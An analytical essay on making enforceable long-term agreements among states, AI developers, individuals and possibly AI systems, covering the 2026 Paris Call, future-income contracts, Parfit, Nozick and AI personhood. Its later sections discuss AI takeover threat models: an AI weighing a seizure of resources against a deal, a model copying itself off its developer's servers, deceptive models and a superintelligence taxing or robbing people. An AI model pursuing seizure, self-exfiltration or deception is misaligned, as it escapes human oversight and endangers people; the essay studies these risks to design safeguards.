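| All | Set up a common framework for testing advanced models and managing their risks, publish test findings that are not sensitive, and share information about serious incidents |
| Governments | Offer whistleblowers secure and confidential channels |
| Developers | Disclose what their models can do, their limitations and their known risks; support independent testing where appropriate; have ways to shut down models they control, including during training and internal use |

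The promise to be able to shut models down is the firmest of these. The promise on independent testing is qualified twice by the word "appropriate" and must also fit existing practices. Governments only recognise a need for laws that settle who is responsible for large-scale damage, including damage across borders. The signatories see value in "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help" with incidents.

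Companies and governments do not sign as equals even here. The text commits every signatory to ensuring "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, under those authorities' oversight. Only a government can make others comply. Each company has in effect promised to obey regulators, some of which belong to governments that also signed.

The Call is very hard to read as a treaty among the governments, or as a contract that one signatory could enforce against another. The Dutch government files it as a "diplomatic statement", and Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without 'teeth,' what can it do?* calls it non-binding. A document with a modest title can still be binding. Heads of state and government can bind their countries by signing, and in 1994 the International Court of Justice held that the signed minutes of a meeting between Bahrain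 and Qatar were a binding agreement. But those minutes recorded definite undertakings about taking a dispute to court. The Call has no deadlines, no procedure for disputes and no date on which it takes effect, and much of its language is too loose for anyone to prove a breach.

Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law scholar at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he had no objections to the text, but that voluntary promises had failed before and would fail again unless regulators followed up. A guarantor could do this, but it would first need a text precise enough to enforce.

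It would also need a list of the signatories. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists the leaders of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway, along with four civil society groups and ten companies: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia. It also states that the declaration remains open to new endorsements. The Dutch copy, from the next day, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom and leaves out Sakana AI, which makes nine countries and nine companies, but it gives the same signature date for all of these signatories.

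The Élysée's *Communiqué : réunion IA et sécurité* (2026) lists the three extra countries' leaders as attending the meeting, so they may have endorsed the text a little later. Sakana AI's disappearance is harder to explain, since the communiqué lists it as attending too. The wording also differs, because the host's version, the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), includes "verification" alongside transparency, incident reporting and risk management as areas for immediate results, and the Canadian copy omits that word. These discrepancies hardly matter in a statement of good intentions, but they could decide whether a country has any obligations under an agreement that a guarantor will enforce for centuries.

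The absences from the Paris Call matter more than the signatures. The United States sent its treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, but did not sign, and neither did China, Google or Meta, as Stanciuc reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026). The governments of the two leading AI powers are therefore missing, although two of the leading American developers signed.

Google and Meta were willing to sign a voluntary accord at home. Their chief executives had joined it on 29 September with President Donald Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. As described in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026), each company would adopt internal controls, have an independent auditor check them and set up a board committee to review the results. Trump called the accord "morally binding", and according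 to its text, some of it might later become law.

A third document from the same autumn, the "Call for Control of Frontier AI Models", did not include companies as signatories. Twenty-two political leaders endorsed it, asking developers to accept mandatory testing before release, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). Treating developers as businesses to regulate is simpler than making them parties, but it secures no promise from them.

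### Whether power should earn a seat

An agreement does little good if it leaves out someone who can wreck it. Suppose D's models can find flaws in any computer system and design weapons that most states could not. On one view, D must then be a party in its own right, with a better claim to a seat than a small country that has no AI industry. International law leaves some room for this. In 1949 the International Court of Justice found that the United Nations could bring claims against states, even though it is not a state. The Court reasoned that a legal system can have different kinds of subjects, depending on the needs of the community.

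The Court, though, considered the tasks that states had given the United Nations, not its strength. The need to bind a powerful actor is a reason to give it duties, but it can have duties without having a state's rights. For example, common article 3 of the Geneva Conventions of 1949 requires both sides in a civil war, including rebels, to treat prisoners humanely, and specifies that this does not change either side's legal status. Governments could therefore accept a rule that restrained rebels without recognising them as equals.

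Giving a seat to every developer above some capability threshold would also give those just below it a reason to race past it, and A and B want the agreement partly in order to stop racing. Many states owe their own standing to past conquests, but a rival of D's can't become a state next year by buying more chips, whereas it might well become as capable as D.

Critics also point out that nobody elected D. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a version of this argument in June 2026, when he urged the leaders of the G7 group of large democracies not to "cede your responsibilities to AI labs like mine", according to Japan Today's *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*. The objection is a good reason to deny D a vote on the agreement's rules, but a poor reason to keep it from signing. D would need a mandate to help decide what other people must do, but it can make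 promises about its own models without one, just as a shopkeeper can sign a lease. Many governments also lack a real mandate, but they at least rule the people they commit, while D's customers have not made D their government.

How much extra influence a developer's seat would give its home country also depends on the powers that come with the seat. Suppose countries A and B and developer D, which is based in A, each have one vote on changes to the agreement, and a majority decides. If A can tell D how to vote, A controls every decision. If changes need unanimity, A gains little from controlling D, because it could already block any change alone. But under unanimity, an independent D could block changes that A and B both wanted, including stricter rules for D.

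The same thing happens with money. Say the agreement gives 45 units each to A and B and 10 to D. If A taxes D at 30%, A ends up with 48 and D keeps 7, but A's citizens may own most of D's shares. B should insist on 50 for itself and let A and D divide the rest.

In Paris, the American companies Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI signed an international declaration that the United States did not sign. Seven weeks earlier, in September, Trump had told the United Nations General Assembly that his country rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI, as Karadeglija reported in *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (2026). Other countries may welcome a company's signature when its government refuses to talk, but they should not mistake it for the country's consent.

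A company's home government can also overrule it. In June 2026 the Trump administration barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's newest models, and the company took the models offline to comply, although it thought the order unwarranted, according to the Associated Press' *French President Urges U.S. to Share Cutting-Edge AI* (2026). If Anthropic had promised a foreign government uninterrupted access, it would have had to break that promise or disobey the order.

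This episode is evidence against the premise that leading developers have escaped their governments' control. It isn't conclusive, because officials can easily see whether a public product is offline but would find it much harder to police a secret training run.

### What D should sign

States A and B should make the treaty, and developer D should sign a separate contract with both of them. In the treaty, A would promise that no developer it is responsible for will build the banned weapons. In the contract, D would make the same promise for itself and agree to admit the guarantor's inspectors. A would also have to promise not to stop D from carrying out the contract. Otherwise, the guarantor could penalize D for obeying A's secrecy laws.

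Company D's own signature is useful even though country A's promise already covers it. If D moves to country C, which never joined the treaty, A's promise may no longer cover D, but D's own contract still binds it. The guarantor can also act against D directly, which is fairer than making A's citizens pay for a breach that D's directors chose. The injured party, B, should be able to recover the cost of a breach from D or from A, but not from both.

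D would get whatever payment it had bargained for and a right to a hearing before any penalty from the guarantor, but no vote on the treaty. D might refuse those terms, and its refusal would matter until the guarantor exists, because A and B may need D's researchers and models to build it. They could pay D generously for that help, but they should not give it a permanent say over everyone else's rules, which would outlast both D's contribution and its lead over its rivals.

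Once the guarantor is running, the case for giving D a seat because of its power mostly disappears. A might be too weak to control D alone, but it could authorise the guarantor to enforce the weapons ban against every company on its territory. If the guarantor is strong enough to make A and B comply, it should easily be able to make D comply too.

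## Can individuals be parties in their own right, and what may they sign away?

A company needs its board's approval to promise away a large part of its future, but an adult can bind herself without anyone's permission. The agreement between A and B includes her only because her government signed for her, and she might want her own deal that the guarantor would enforce.

A person's government may have struck a bad bargain or let its leader keep the proceeds. But even an honest government signs one set of terms for everybody, and its citizens want different things. Some would give up a chance of enormous wealth for a modest but reliable sum, and others would make the opposite trade.

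People can usually make such trades under ordinary contract law. They need a guarantor only if the courts would refuse to enforce the contract, or would be too weak to enforce it by the time it came due. A reader of Forethought's *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* objected that powerful parties have often broken their deals. National courts might well be unable to enforce a contract against someone who had won the output of a star.

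### Two deals between individuals

In one of Forethought's examples, Annie and Bob don't know whether governments will auction space resources to private buyers. The resources might be permits to capture a fraction of the Sun's energy, or part-ownership of other stars. An auction would make them both much richer. Bob is cautious and Annie isn't, so he agrees to pay her if the auction happens, and she agrees to pay him if it doesn't.

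In Forethought's example of such a deal, the two outcomes are equally likely. Without the deal, each person would have 100 units in the rich outcome and 10 in the poor one. Under the deal, Bob pays Annie 30 units in the rich outcome, and she pays him 8 in the poor one. Annie values every unit equally, so she values her prospects at their average. Bob cares about the order of magnitude of what he owns, as the two great powers did in the earlier example, so an even chance of 100 or 10 is worth as much to him as a guaranteed 31.6.

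| | Rich outcome | Poor outcome | Value beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annie without the deal | 100 | 10 | 55 |
| Annie with the deal | 130 | 2 | 66 |
| Bob without the deal | 100 | 10 | 31.6 |
| Bob with the deal | 70 | 18 | 35.5 |

Both are better off when they sign. But Annie has an even chance of ending up with 2 units, and few people care as little about losing most of what they own as she does in the model.

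The other example is a wager on moral realism, the view that there are facts about what is good that don't depend on anyone's opinion. Ava badly wants to do the most good if such facts exist, and cares much less about having resources if they don't. Ben's motives are the same either way. They agree that Ben will pay Ava if realism turns out to be roughly correct, and Ava will pay Ben if it doesn't.

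No court could say who had won the wager, so Ava and Ben appoint an AI model as arbiter. They choose a developer they both roughly trust, and agree on the wording of the question, the date they will ask it, and the tests of fairness and rigour the model must pass first. The model reviews what people have learned by then and does its own reasoning. It can rule for either of them or cancel the wager.

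Forethought calculates the gains from a similar wager, on whether the best outcome is the one with the most total wellbeing. Ava thinks there is a 10% chance that this view is true, and that each unit of resources would then do 100 times as much good. She and Ben each start with 50 units. Ben promises her all 50 of his if the view is true, in return for 6 of hers if it is false. Ava's expected impact rises from 545 to about 1,040, and Ben's expected holdings rise from 50 to 50.4. Trading with a large market of people like Ben could raise Ava's expected impact about ninefold.

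With that much at stake, people would have a strong motive to tamper with the arbiter's training. The guarantor could check that nobody had tampered with it and that the agreed model had answered the agreed question. The guarantor should not answer the question itself, because ruling on what is good goes well beyond enforcing agreements.

### Promises of money that nobody has yet

Whether such deals are enforceable today depends on how the new wealth reaches people. If governments auction it, Annie and Bob can stake money they already have, leave it with a neutral holder, and let the winner bid with all of it. Radio spectrum is a precedent. Nobody could legally own it in the early twentieth century, but the first American auction of spectrum licences raised more than $600 million.

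A government might instead give every citizen a certificate for an equal fraction of the stars it controls. If the certificates were worth far more than everything people own now, anyone making a large wager would have to stake certificates they hadn't received yet. Forethought says that in most common-law countries, people generally cannot assign income they expect from a contract that doesn't exist yet. The law also restricts sales of guaranteed future income, to protect the seller.

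However, courts sometimes enforce promises to share future income. In 2017 the baseball player Fernando Tatis Jr., then 18, took $2 million from an investment firm in return for 10% of his future earnings. Four years later he signed a $340 million contract, 10% of which is $34 million. He argued that the firm had fraudulently induced him to sign the 2017 deal, according to Sports Illustrated's *Why Fernando Tatis Jr. Will Have to Pay an Investment Fund 10%*. In May 2026 a San Diego court upheld the deal and an arbitrator's decision against him, the Times of San Diego (2026) reported.

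According to Ubirata Online, the judge ruled that Tatis had brought his challenge too late, and Tatis plans to appeal. The case is therefore weak evidence that courts consider such contracts fair, but it shows that a promise of future income can have value. A promise of star certificates would be harder to enforce, because Tatis already had a career when he signed, while no government has yet offered anyone a star.

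A guarantor could enforce these promises whether or not a court would. That would remove the obstacle to Annie and Bob's deal, but courts' reluctance to enforce such promises would no longer protect people who sign foolishly.

### What people may not sell

The extreme case is a contract to become a slave. In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued that such a contract should be void even if the person signed it willingly. In his view, we let people make their own choices out of respect for their liberty, and a man who sells himself gives up all his later liberty in a single act, so the principle of freedom cannot justify the sale. Nozick thought a free system would allow it. If the guarantor enforced such contracts, a slave who changed his mind could never escape.

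Mill thought his reasoning applied far beyond slavery. He doubted that any contract should be irrevocable unless it concerned money or something worth money. Annie and Bob's deal concerns money, so it seems to fall within his exception. But people who lose money today can often earn more, and Forethought warns that this may stop being true after powerful AI arrives. Someone who had signed away every future claim might then depend on the buyer for food and shelter, a condition close to the one Mill wanted to prevent.

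Bankruptcy law lets ruined people clear many of their debts and start again. A guarantor should preserve a similar protection, perhaps a minimum income that no creditor can take, whatever the contract says.

Duress would release Bob from the deal if Annie had threatened him, and mistake might if both had misunderstood what a permit allowed. Neither doctrine would help him if he had merely failed to imagine what he might do with a thousand times his present wealth. He could still plead unconscionability if Annie had exploited his confusion to get absurdly one-sided terms.

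Bans on selling votes protect other voters as well as the seller. Most democracies have them so that political influence doesn't simply follow wealth. If a public body managed space resources for everyone, influence over that body might be all that people had to trade. Forethought notes that Americans in different states can in effect legally swap votes, each voting for the other's preferred candidate, and guesses that the law would also allow swaps that depend on a future event.

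That may be right for a single election, but a guarantor would make vote trading much more dangerous. A secret ballot discourages buyers because they cannot check how a seller voted. A guarantor that monitored compliance could check the vote and hold the seller to the bargain for life. It should refuse to enforce any sale of votes, and any vote swap that lasts longer than one election.

### Tests, caps and cancellation

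Forethought's proposed test of understanding could establish that Bob knows what he will owe if there is an auction. Testing whether he has good judgement would be much harder, and people already disagree about how much understanding to require for organ donation or euthanasia. Whoever writes the test also decides who may trade. The founders should be wary of giving anyone that power, because officials in the American South once used literacy tests to keep Black citizens from voting.

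A cap is easier to apply. If people could stake no more than 10% of their eventual claims, Annie could give up at most 1 unit in the poor outcome. If Bob gives her 5 in the rich one in return, her prospects are worth 57 instead of 55, and his 32.3 instead of 31.6. Each gets less than a fifth of the gain from the full deal, but Annie keeps at least 9 units. Giving up the rest of the gain seems reasonable to protect people from ruin, especially while nobody has much experience of such deals.

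The guarantor would have to add up all of a person's deals, or someone could sell their entire claim in ten separate tenths. The cap also wouldn't prevent great concentrations of wealth, since a buyer who acquired a tenth of everyone's claim would own at least a tenth of everything. Forethought also mentions a limit on how much any one person may own, which would address concentration more directly.

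The clause that lets a future model cancel a badly conceived deal would also need limits. If Bob owes 30 units after an auction, he has a strong reason to claim that he reasoned badly when he signed. The model would have to judge his reasoning without considering how the deal turned out. Annie would offer him worse terms if she thought the model might cancel the deal whenever she won. The people who most need such a clause are the least likely to ask for one, so it may need to be compulsory, especially for deals over future income. A deadline for cancellation, perhaps ten years after payment, would let Annie eventually rely on keeping the money.

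### Russia's vouchers

Forethought cites Russia's privatisation in the 1990s as a warning. Some 144 million Russians received vouchers with a face value of about $25 each, according to The Irish Times' *Why privatisation is still a dirty word to Russians*. Recipients could use the vouchers to buy part of their own employer, bid for shares in other companies, or invest in a fund. Forethought says most people sold their vouchers almost immediately for trivial sums, and a few insiders became extremely wealthy.

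A mid-1994 poll contradicts the first part of that account. According to The Moscow Times' *Jury Is Out On Voucher Privatization*, only 30% of Russians had sold their vouchers for cash. Another 12% had given them away, 12% had done nothing with them, and an estimated 46% had invested them.

Many of the investors did badly too. Some put their vouchers into unlicensed funds whose directors disappeared with the proceeds. Kraakman, Black and Tarassova had supported rapid mass privatisation, but concluded in *Russian Privatization and Corporate Governance* (2000) that it was likely to let managers and controlling shareholders enrich themselves unless a country could police them. The gas company Gazprom acquired a tenth of its own shares in return for vouchers, and later sold them very cheaply to firms owned largely by relatives and associates of its top executives (Treisman 2010, *"Loans for Shares"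 Revisited*).

A test of understanding or a cap on sales might have protected the people who sold for cash, but it would have done little for those who kept their stake and then lost it to a dishonest fund or manager. These people needed someone to make the funds and companies keep their promises, which a guarantor could do well. If governments ever hand out claims to the stars, they should set up that protection before trading begins.

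### The young Russian and his wife

Even with good advice and a fair price, Bob may regret his deal because he has come to care about different things. The philosopher Derek Parfit described a case like this in *Later selves and moral principles* (1973) and returned to it in *Reasons and Persons* (1984).

A young Russian in the nineteenth century will inherit vast estates in a few years. He is a socialist and means to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. So he signs a document that will give the land away automatically, and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He makes her promise to refuse if he ever asks. He tells her that if he loses his ideals, she should think that he has ceased to exist and that the man asking is only his "corrupted later self". In middle age he asks for her consent and says that he releases her from her promise.

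The person who received a promise can normally cancel it, unless something clouds his judgement. A smoker who has made a friend promise to withhold cigarettes, for example, can't cancel the promise by begging for one. The middle-aged Russian is thinking clearly and has changed his mind, but Parfit argues that his wife may still reasonably feel bound. On Parfit's view, psychological connections such as memories, intentions and traits of character are what matter in a person's survival, and they can hold to a greater or lesser degree. The wife may believe that she made her promise to an earlier self, and that only that self could have released her.

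Beck (1989), in *Parfit and the Russians*, objects that this reasoning undermines the gift as well. If people can bind only their present selves, as Parfit suggests, the young man had no right to give away land that his later self would inherit. Beck adds that the wife has also changed over the past twenty years or so, and that if she has changed as much as her husband, her promise no longer binds her.

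A guarantor that would not change over those twenty years could take the wife's place. But the wife could decide that the older man had a point, whereas a perfect guarantor would hold him to the young man's wishes for ever. Whether it should depends on who else has a claim. If the young man bound only himself and nobody gave anything in return, the older man should be able to cancel the gift, perhaps after a year's delay in case he is acting on impulse. If the peasants had built houses on the land because of his promise, he should need their agreement to cancel it.

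Bob's deal with Annie is an exchange, so releasing him from it is up to her. An older Bob can't fairly disown his debts by arguing that a very different person signed the deal, because he still has that person's house and savings.

This reply is less convincing for very long lives. Parfit imagines people with everlasting bodies whose distinctive memories and plans last only about 500 years. A chain of overlapping connections links each of them to their distant past, but eventually they share no memory or intention with the person they once were. Suppose that at 30 Bob promises 10% of his income for ever. At 700, he may not remember signing or have anything left of what he got in return.

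Parfit finds it plausible that a person's commitments weaken as their psychological connections to their earlier self weaken, and he thinks this helps explain why many countries stop prosecuting crimes after a certain time. Claims on a person's income could lapse in the same way, perhaps after fifty years. Nobody needs such a rule today, because people stop earning when they die.

Parfit also imagines a person dividing into two, each as closely connected to the original as anyone is to themselves tomorrow. If Bob divided while he owed 10% of his income, each of the new people could reasonably owe 10% of his own. If he owed a fixed 30 units, they should share the debt, or Annie would collect 60. The founders would also have to stop each of them from claiming a full citizen's share of the stars, since people could then multiply their shares by dividing, much as a state could by splitting itself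 in two. (Copies of AI systems raise the same problem.)

### People who refuse to sign

Some people will reject every deal on offer. Nozick had to account for such people in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) because he wanted to show that a minimal state could arise without violating anyone's rights.

Nozick begins with people who have no government and hire private agencies to protect them. An agency that wins most of its conflicts attracts more clients, until it dominates its territory. A few independents still enforce their own rights. One of them might decide that a client robbed him, and try to punish the client after a trial the client has no reason to trust. Nozick argues that the agency may stop him, because its clients are entitled to resist punishment by unreliable or unfair methods. The independent has the same right against the agency, but he is too weak to use it. In practice,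 the agency alone decides who may use force against its clients.

Some independents would have punished only the guilty, so the agency has stopped them from doing something that might have harmed no one. Nozick holds that people who forbid a risky activity for their own safety must compensate those the ban disadvantages. If drivers keep someone with epilepsy off the roads, for example, they should help pay for other transport. The cheapest way to compensate the independents is usually to protect them in disputes with the agency's clients. The agency then protects everyone in the territory and becomes a minimal state.

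Critics have attacked almost every step of Nozick's argument, and he never responded to them, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick’s Political Philosophy*. An objection set out in Mises Wire is that the argument stops at an arbitrary point. If success keeps attracting clients, the agency should eventually sign up everyone, but Nozick needs a substantial number of independents to remain outside. This hardly affects a guarantor, because some people would surely refuse to sign however well it worked. The anarchist Murray Rothbard criticises each stage in Mises Daily's *Robert Nozick and the Immaculate Conception of the State*, and objects that no payment could compensate someone who opposes the state on principle.

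Varden (2009), in *Nozick's Reply to the Anarchist*, argues that compensating independents, the people who haven't joined the protection agency, cannot remedy the infringement of their procedural rights. If the agency was entitled to stop them, it didn't need to pay for permission, and if it wasn't, paying them afterwards doesn't mean they consented. This is a serious problem for a guarantor that claims its authority rests on consent. The guarantor's best answer is that its right to stop a refuser comes from the danger he poses, and that compensation only makes the burden fairer.

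Like a state outside a treaty, someone who refuses to sign owes the signatories nothing under their deal. Danger would still justify stopping her from building a weapon that could kill millions, but it would not justify taking a tenth of her income or keeping her off an asteroid that Annie and Bob had divided between them.

A guarantor that acted only against consenting people could therefore enforce all the deals over resources, but it probably couldn't keep the peace. If only one person in a million refused to sign, a world of 8 billion people would have 8,000 refusers. If each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of launching a catastrophic attack in any year, there would be, on average, about four such attacks every five years. Today very few individuals could do so much harm, and police can deal with most of those who try. Advanced AI may give many more people the ability to launch such attacks.

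To prevent such attacks, the guarantor would need the signatories to delegate their right of self-defence to it, as it would against states outside a treaty. The jointly built military that Forethought describes would have a similar power, since it would also keep order. Almost everything people do carries some risk to others, so if the guarantor could decide which risks were too great, it would be making policy for people who had never agreed to it. The founders should instead publish a short list of forbidden acts, such as building weapons of mass destruction, and apply it equally to signatories and refusers. Refusers should be able to challenge any action against them, and should get the same protection from violence as everyone else. If the ban also closed a laboratory that someone had used for harmless research, the signatories should pay for the loss.

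## Can AI systems be parties, and is the guarantor one of them?

Many of the agreements described so far would involve AI systems at some stage. Annie's AI agent might negotiate with Bob's, and D would use its own models to carry out what it promised A and B. An AI system can be a tool for making or keeping someone else's promise, a party with its own obligations, or the enforcer, and each role needs different rules.

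### When an AI signs for someone else

If Annie's and Bob's AI agents settle the terms of a deal while their users are asleep, Annie and Bob would probably have a binding contract in the United States. Nearly every state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, which lets two "electronic agents" form a contract even if no person reviewed the terms. The law treats the agents as tools, so the people who use them are the parties and the agents owe nothing.

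Users have found it hard to disown what such a tool does. In 2022 a chatbot wrongly told an Air Canada customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected the argument in 2024 and made the airline pay. California has ruled out a similar defence by statute. Since January 2026, according to The National Law Review's *U.S. AI Law* (2026), a company that developed, modified or used an AI system may not answer a claim for harm by arguing that the system caused it autonomously. (That rule is about harm and doesn't mention contracts.)

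Contracts made by mistake are harder cases. In 2017 a fault at the cryptocurrency exchange Quoine led a trading program owned by the firm B2C2 to sell at about 250 times the market price. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, but Singapore's Court of Appeal held in 2020 that it had no right to. To decide whether B2C2 had knowingly exploited a mistake, the court looked at what its programmer had known, and found that he had not knowingly exploited one. This test works for a program that follows fixed rules. But an AI agent that invents its own terms may reach a bargain that no programmer or user had in mind, and it is unclear whose knowledge a court should then examine.

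A guarantor could prevent some of these disputes by requiring every agent to carry a record of what its user has authorised. Bob would then know whether Annie's agent may stake 8 units or 80, and the guarantor would refuse to enforce anything above the limit. For permanent agreements, it should also ask Annie to confirm the terms herself.

### The case for AI parties

The law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein want to go further. According to *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (2025), they propose giving AI systems economic rights like those of a corporation, which can make contracts, own property, sue and be sued.

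Advocates of letting AI systems make agreements mainly argue that it would make humans safer. Some AI systems may come to pursue goals that their developers never intended. Salib told Transformer, in *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?*, that a system with no lawful way to pursue its goals is left with only the uncooperative option. Suppose an AI has a 10% chance of seizing 1,000 units, and its developer will shut it down if it fails. If it values every unit equally, the attempt is worth 100 units to it, so a secure offer of 150 is better. But if its chance of success rises to 90%, it would reject any offer below 900. Developers would therefore have to make such deals early, unless a guarantor kept the chance of a successful seizure low.

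Property would also give an AI something to lose. AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026) points out that a judge could fine an AI or cut off its computing power, and that these penalties might deter it even if it isn't conscious. Corporations aren't conscious either, although the people who run them fear prison and lawsuits.

Alexa Pan, who studies such deals at the AI safety group Redwood Research, thinks an AI only has to act as if it can make deals. She thinks legal rights would make deals easier to enforce but are not necessary. In one experiment that Transformer describes, researchers gave the model Claude 3 Opus a chance to object to tasks openly instead of deceiving them. In some versions they offered up to $4,000 for causes the model chose. It accepted the deals more than 75% of the time, and the researchers paid. The chance to object changed the model's behaviour,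 but there is little sign that the money did, since it had no more effect than an offer to pass the model's objections to a member of staff.

Pan's standard seems right for an exchange that both sides complete at once, such as paying an AI to reveal a flaw it has hidden in some code. A permanent agreement also requires that the AI consent freely and still exist when its duties fall due. D can retrain a model until it accepts any terms, so its acceptance may show only the effect of that training. D can also lie to it. Developers often test models with invented situations, and a model that has learned this has little reason to believe an offer is real. Transformer reports a proposal that developers mark genuine offers with a credible "honest" tag and compensate models they have deceived in safety tests. A guarantor could make such a tag more trustworthy by certifying the offer and holding the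 payment.

### Laws against AI personhood

American law currently gives AI systems no rights or duties of their own. According to AI Frontiers, legislators in twelve states have introduced bills since 2022 to keep it that way, and Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee have enacted theirs. Utah's law bars governmental entities from granting or recognising legal personhood in an AI. Newer bills in Missouri, Ohio and Wisconsin would also declare that AI systems are not conscious.

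Some of this legislation had little to do with AI at first. Voters in Everett, Washington, gave a local river legal rights in 2024, and a state legislator responded with a bill denying legal status to AI, along with weather and astronomical objects. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) found the same list of eleven categories in bills from Washington, South Carolina and Missouri, with definitions copied from Utah. *Can AI be conscious in Ohio* identifies three other motives: religious belief, child safety and the fear that companies will blame their machines for harm.

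The fear about blame is reasonable, because if D could make its model the only party to a contract and give that model almost no money, A and B would have nobody worth suing. Personhood could also help an AI gain wealth and influence. In *Superintelligence and Law* (2026), the legal scholar Noam Kolt compares AI systems to corporations, which used their legal recognition to shape the law to serve their own, sometimes antisocial, ends.

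Another common objection is that rights presuppose duties. *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026) recounts how American courts used this reasoning to deny animals personhood. Critics replied that infants have no duties either and are still persons. The objection is weaker against an AI than against an animal, since an AI can read a contract and perhaps carry it out.

The bans may be easier to avoid than their sponsors expect. According to AI Frontiers, they leave open whether someone may set up a company run by AI agents. The company would be the legal person, and A and B could contract with it as they do with D.

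The case for AI personhood is stronger when no one can find the AI's owner. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) describes a hypothetical agent that is still running years after its owner's death, and compares it to a ship. Under maritime law, a claimant can sue a ship itself and have the authorities arrest it, so the claimant has a remedy even if the owner is absent. A similar rule would let a guarantor freeze an abandoned agent's funds and stop its computers without deciding whether the agent was a person in any deeper sense.

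That case doesn't extend to agents that states deploy. *Treaty-Following AI* argues that making them persons in international law would separate them from the states whose promises they are meant to carry out, and would require negotiators to decide whether the agents should sign too. Leaving the agents' status unclear is also risky, because a clever agent might reason that a treaty between states doesn't apply to it. The paper suggests that the treaty should name the model families or registered instances it covers.

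### Promises from an AI that expects to grow stronger

Even if the law allowed an AI to sign an agreement, it might not keep its word. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that superintelligence would kill everyone. In *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, part of the book's online supplement, they consider a young AI that people could still shut down. They advise people to refuse if it offers to spend a large part of the universe's resources on a wonderful future for humanity in exchange for being allowed to become superintelligent.

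Yudkowsky and Soares think the AI would have no sense of honour to hold it to the deal. People often keep promises even when cheating would benefit them, because a general dislike of cheating was easier for natural selection to produce than a precise concern for long-term reputation. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that AI training would happen to produce the same dislike. Once the AI was powerful, it would have no practical reason to keep its word either, because nobody could punish it.

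Some AIs might be able to bind themselves sincerely, but people couldn't tell which. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to buying a used car that is worth $10,000 if it works and nothing if it doesn't. A buyer should pay $8,000 only if the car has at least an 80% chance of working. If the sellers can see that the buyer knows nothing about cars, they will offer the broken ones. A superintelligence could likewise reason that people would have released it whether or not it meant to honor the deal, so their trust gives it no reason to do so.

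A 2014 paper describes simple programs that can read each other's code. One of them, FairBot, cooperates only if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it. Two FairBots always cooperate, even when written differently. Promises can therefore work between agents that understand each other well enough, but people do not yet understand AI systems that well.

If an outside guarantor enforces the agreement, this argument largely doesn't apply to AIs weaker than the guarantor. Suppose one of D's models promises never to copy itself outside D's servers. A and B then only need to know that the guarantor can detect a copy and stop it, rather than what the model will do when it is much more capable. The model has a practical reason to comply, whether or not it is honourable. This works only as long as the model stays weaker than the guarantor, so the agreement would have to limit the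 model's growth or let the guarantor grow ahead of it. The bargain that Yudkowsky and Soares reject might be acceptable if the AI could never outgrow the guarantor.

The same reply does not work for the guarantor, since nothing stronger could punish it. A promise from it to A and B would add very little. They don't need the promise if they understand the guarantor well enough to know that it will enforce the terms faithfully, and without that understanding, the promise is no evidence that it will. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that two superintelligences could supervise the building of a third that both trust, and hand over power to it in small steps. States could copy the gradual handover, but they would struggle to inspect the new system as well as two superintelligences could.

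The claim that no AI will have anything like honour is a forecast based on a comparison with evolution, not on experiments with superintelligent systems. Developers might find a way to train a stable disposition to keep agreements. But the argument about practical reasons holds whatever the training produces, and anyone who builds a guarantor risks everything on its disposition.

### Would self-interest be enough?

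The economist Henry Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, argues that a superintelligence might treat people tolerably even if it cared nothing for them. He imagines an AI that wants a resource people produce, such as zinc for making paperclips. He first assumes that people can punish theft, then removes their advantages.

| People's position | What the AI does | What this requires |
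|---|---|---|
| They can punish theft | Trades | Punishing costs people less than letting the theft go, and leaves the AI worse off than trading |
| They can't punish it, but can flee to a rival AI | Takes part of their output | The AI is patient enough |
| They can't punish it or flee | Taxes their output | The AI is patient enough |
| They face an AI with only one chance to take from them, but can choose how much to produce | Pays in advance for future output | The AI is patient enough |

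Suppose a single AI rules everyone and would get 100 units this year by stealing everything, but only 10 a year after that, because people would have little reason to work. Taxing would bring it 30 a year forever. Let δ be the value it puts today on a unit it will receive next year. Taxing is worth 30/(1 − δ) and stealing is worth 100 + 10δ/(1 − δ), so the AI prefers taxing if δ is at least about 0.78. Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient because it could back itself up and live indefinitely.

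In the last case, people threaten to produce only what they need to survive. The AI can't steal goods that don't exist yet, so it pays for them in advance. If trading is worth 80 to it and ignoring people is worth 60, it will pay as long as it values the delayed goods at no less than three quarters of their full worth.

The weak assumption is that the AI needs people's output. Suppose that, after stealing everything, it could put its own machines on the land and produce 40 units a year. Stealing would then bring it more than taxing this year and every later year, so people would be unprotected however patient the AI was. Thompson replies that even an AI that is better at everything might leave routine work to people, because its own time has more valuable uses. But that doesn't guarantee a wage people can live on, and the AI might have a better use for the land and energy that keep them alive.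 He also considers an AI that needs nothing from people but harms them as a side effect, and suggests they could pay it to stop, though they would need to own something it values.

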